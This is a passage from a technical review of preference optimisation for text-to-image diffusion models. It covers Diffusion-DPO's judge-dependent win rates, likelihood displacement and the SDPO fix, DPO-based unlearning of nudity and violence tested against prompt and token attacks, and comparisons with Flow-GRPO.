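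The two SDXL rows also show why copying baseline scores is risky. Both rows nominally use the same model and benchmark, yet their untrained scores differ by 0.23, twice the gain from Diffusion-DPO in the second row.

Diffusion-DPO's win rate also depends on the judge. Fu and colleagues compared its images with those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same prompts. Diffusion-DPO won 76% of the comparisons according to PickScore but only 58% according to CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic votes, so it naturally favours a model trained on votes from the same website.

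### When both errors rise

Likelihood displacement has a counterpart in image generation. Fu and colleagues tracked the errors while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The margin widened as intended, but the policy's error rose on both the chosen and the rejected images, as in the right-hand column of the table of two policies above.

The images also deteriorated over 2,000 updates with batches of 2,048 pairs, as colours became oversaturated and textures broke down. In longer runs, the automatic scores rose at first, then levelled off or fell, much like the win rates in the over-optimisation experiments on Reddit summaries. The policy got worse at cleaning up the images people preferred, which is clearly not what training on those preferences was meant to achieve. But the prediction error is only a stand-in for probability, so this isn't a direct measurement of displacement.

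The remedy that Fu and colleagues propose is to weaken the push against the rejected image whenever it would hurt the chosen one. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the errors on the chosen and rejected images, and let λ scale the second push. For a small step with learning rate η, the error on the chosen image changes by about

−η × ( g_c · g_c − λ × g_c · g_r )

Suppose g_c is (1, 0) and g_r is (2, 1). The inner product of g_c with itself is 1, and with g_r it is 2. With λ at 1, as in ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the error on the chosen image therefore rises by η. With λ at 0.5, the error on the chosen image stays the same and the error on the rejected image rises. SDPO sets λ separately for each update, using gradients at the network's output because gradients for all the parameters would make training about 70% slower.

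On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDPO raised Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62. SFT scored slightly higher, though SDPO did better than SFT on some other scores. This result used a λ of one tenth of its computed limit, which removes most of the push against the rejected image when the two gradients are similar. For this model and dataset, much of the benefit may therefore come from making DPO behave more like SFT. On SDXL, where SFT didn't help, SDPO raised ImageReward only from 1.02 to 1.03. The Diffusion-DPO baseline used its official settings, and since its scores peaked early in long runs, stopping sooner might have closed some of the gap.

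Other papers report the same problem. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026), on video, finds that similar samples can cause displacement under Flow-DPO, as similar answers can in text, and adds a penalty much like DPO-Positive's. *PrefPI* (2026), which isn't about images, uses repeated rounds of Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, in which the rejected sample's contribution had to be capped to keep training stable.

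### Removing unsafe images

Park and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO for unlearning. They wanted the model to lose the ability to draw unsafe content, whatever the prompt. Earlier methods had mostly trained models to treat an unsafe prompt as if it were a safe one. Attackers could get round this with other words, or with nonsense strings that have the same effect on the model.

They needed pairs that differ only in the content to be removed, because a model trained only to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest might also forget women and forests. They generated an unsafe image with the prompt "naked", added noise up to 75% of the full schedule, and had the model remove the noise with the prompt "dressed" while steering it away from "naked". The new image kept the rough composition of the old one and became the chosen answer. They made 256 such pairs for nudity, although 64 worked about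 as well. For violence, they trained separate add-ons for blood, suffering, guns and horror, then merged them.

These pairs are much better matched than a biography and "I don't know". Their similarity could also make displacement more likely, as in the video study, but Park and colleagues didn't track the errors on chosen images. They found that DPO's built-in constraint was too weak to preserve the model's other abilities, so they added a penalty for any change in the model's prediction when the input is pure noise. Since pure noise contains no trace of an unsafe image, the penalty shouldn't interfere with forgetting. Without this penalty, ordinary images became unrecognisable when beta was low.

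They tested the result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three kinds of attack. Two search for prompts that get past the defence, and the third uses the model's weights to learn a special token that brings the unsafe content back. For nudity, the trained model withstood nearly 90% of attempts of each kind, and did better than three prompt-based unlearning methods with similar side effects. The results for violence were weaker, which the researchers attribute to violence being a more abstract concept.

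Beta controlled the trade-off. The researchers tried values from 100 to 2,000, which look enormous next to the usual 0.1 because here beta multiplies differences in prediction error instead of log-ratios. To measure side effects, they used FID, a distance between generated and real photographs on which lower is better:

| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 13.5 |
| Nudity removed, beta 250 | 13.6 |
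| Violence removed, beta 1,000 | 13.4 |
| Violence removed, beta 500 | 18.3 |

Under the attack that used the weights, the model produced completely corrupted pictures, which count as successful defences because the detector finds no nudity in them. Park and colleagues take the corruption as a sign that resisting such an attack requires removing the internal features, not just bypassing them. The toxicity studies found only bypassing in GPT-2, but they didn't train with pairs like these or push the model nearly as hard.

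The experiment also doesn't show how much DPO itself contributed. The competing methods all worked through prompts, so the advantage could come from training on images. SFT on the safe versions would have been a useful baseline. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the approach to faster generators.

### Diffusion-DPO against online reinforcement learning

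*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. The team's leading members had also developed Flow-DPO, so they are less likely to have set up the DPO baseline carelessly. A different team wrote the DPO survey.

Every method generated the same number of images per prompt, and a reward model or an object detector scored them. GRPO learned from the whole group, while DPO took the best image as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. Offline DPO used images from the original model throughout, while online DPO switched to a newer copy of the policy every 40 steps. GRPO did best on both tasks (human preference and arranging objects in a scene), followed by online DPO and then offline DPO. GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. Liu and colleagues show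 DPO's results only as training curves, but they did search for a good beta for online DPO and found that training could collapse if beta was too small.

Fresh data also helped in Lanchantin and colleagues' text experiments, but GRPO's clear lead over online DPO did not appear there. DPO's approximation of the probabilities may partly explain the difference. Flow-GRPO adds a little randomness to each generation step, so each step is a draw from a bell curve with a known formula. The policy has just generated the image, so its path is known too, and GRPO can compute the probability of every step directly. The DPO baseline has to rely on prediction errors instead. DPO also used only two images from each group, although using every pair made little difference in the text experiments on mathematics.

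*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. It tests models that produce images token by token, like text, so their exact probabilities are available. With equal numbers of images and the same reward models, DPO did better than GRPO on tasks like those in training, and GRPO did better on unfamiliar ones. The models and tasks differ from those in Flow-GRPO, so we can't attribute DPO's second place there entirely to the approximation.

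Online training can also degrade images. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, GenEval accuracy still reached 95%, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the quality score was 4.01. When they trained for human preference without the penalty, quality did not fall, but the model produced nearly the same image each time.

Research since then has concentrated on GRPO. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several successors to Flow-GRPO on the same base model. The best reaches 97% on GenEval with about a third fewer training steps than Flow-GRPO. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes many different GRPO variants in industrial systems, all built within a year.
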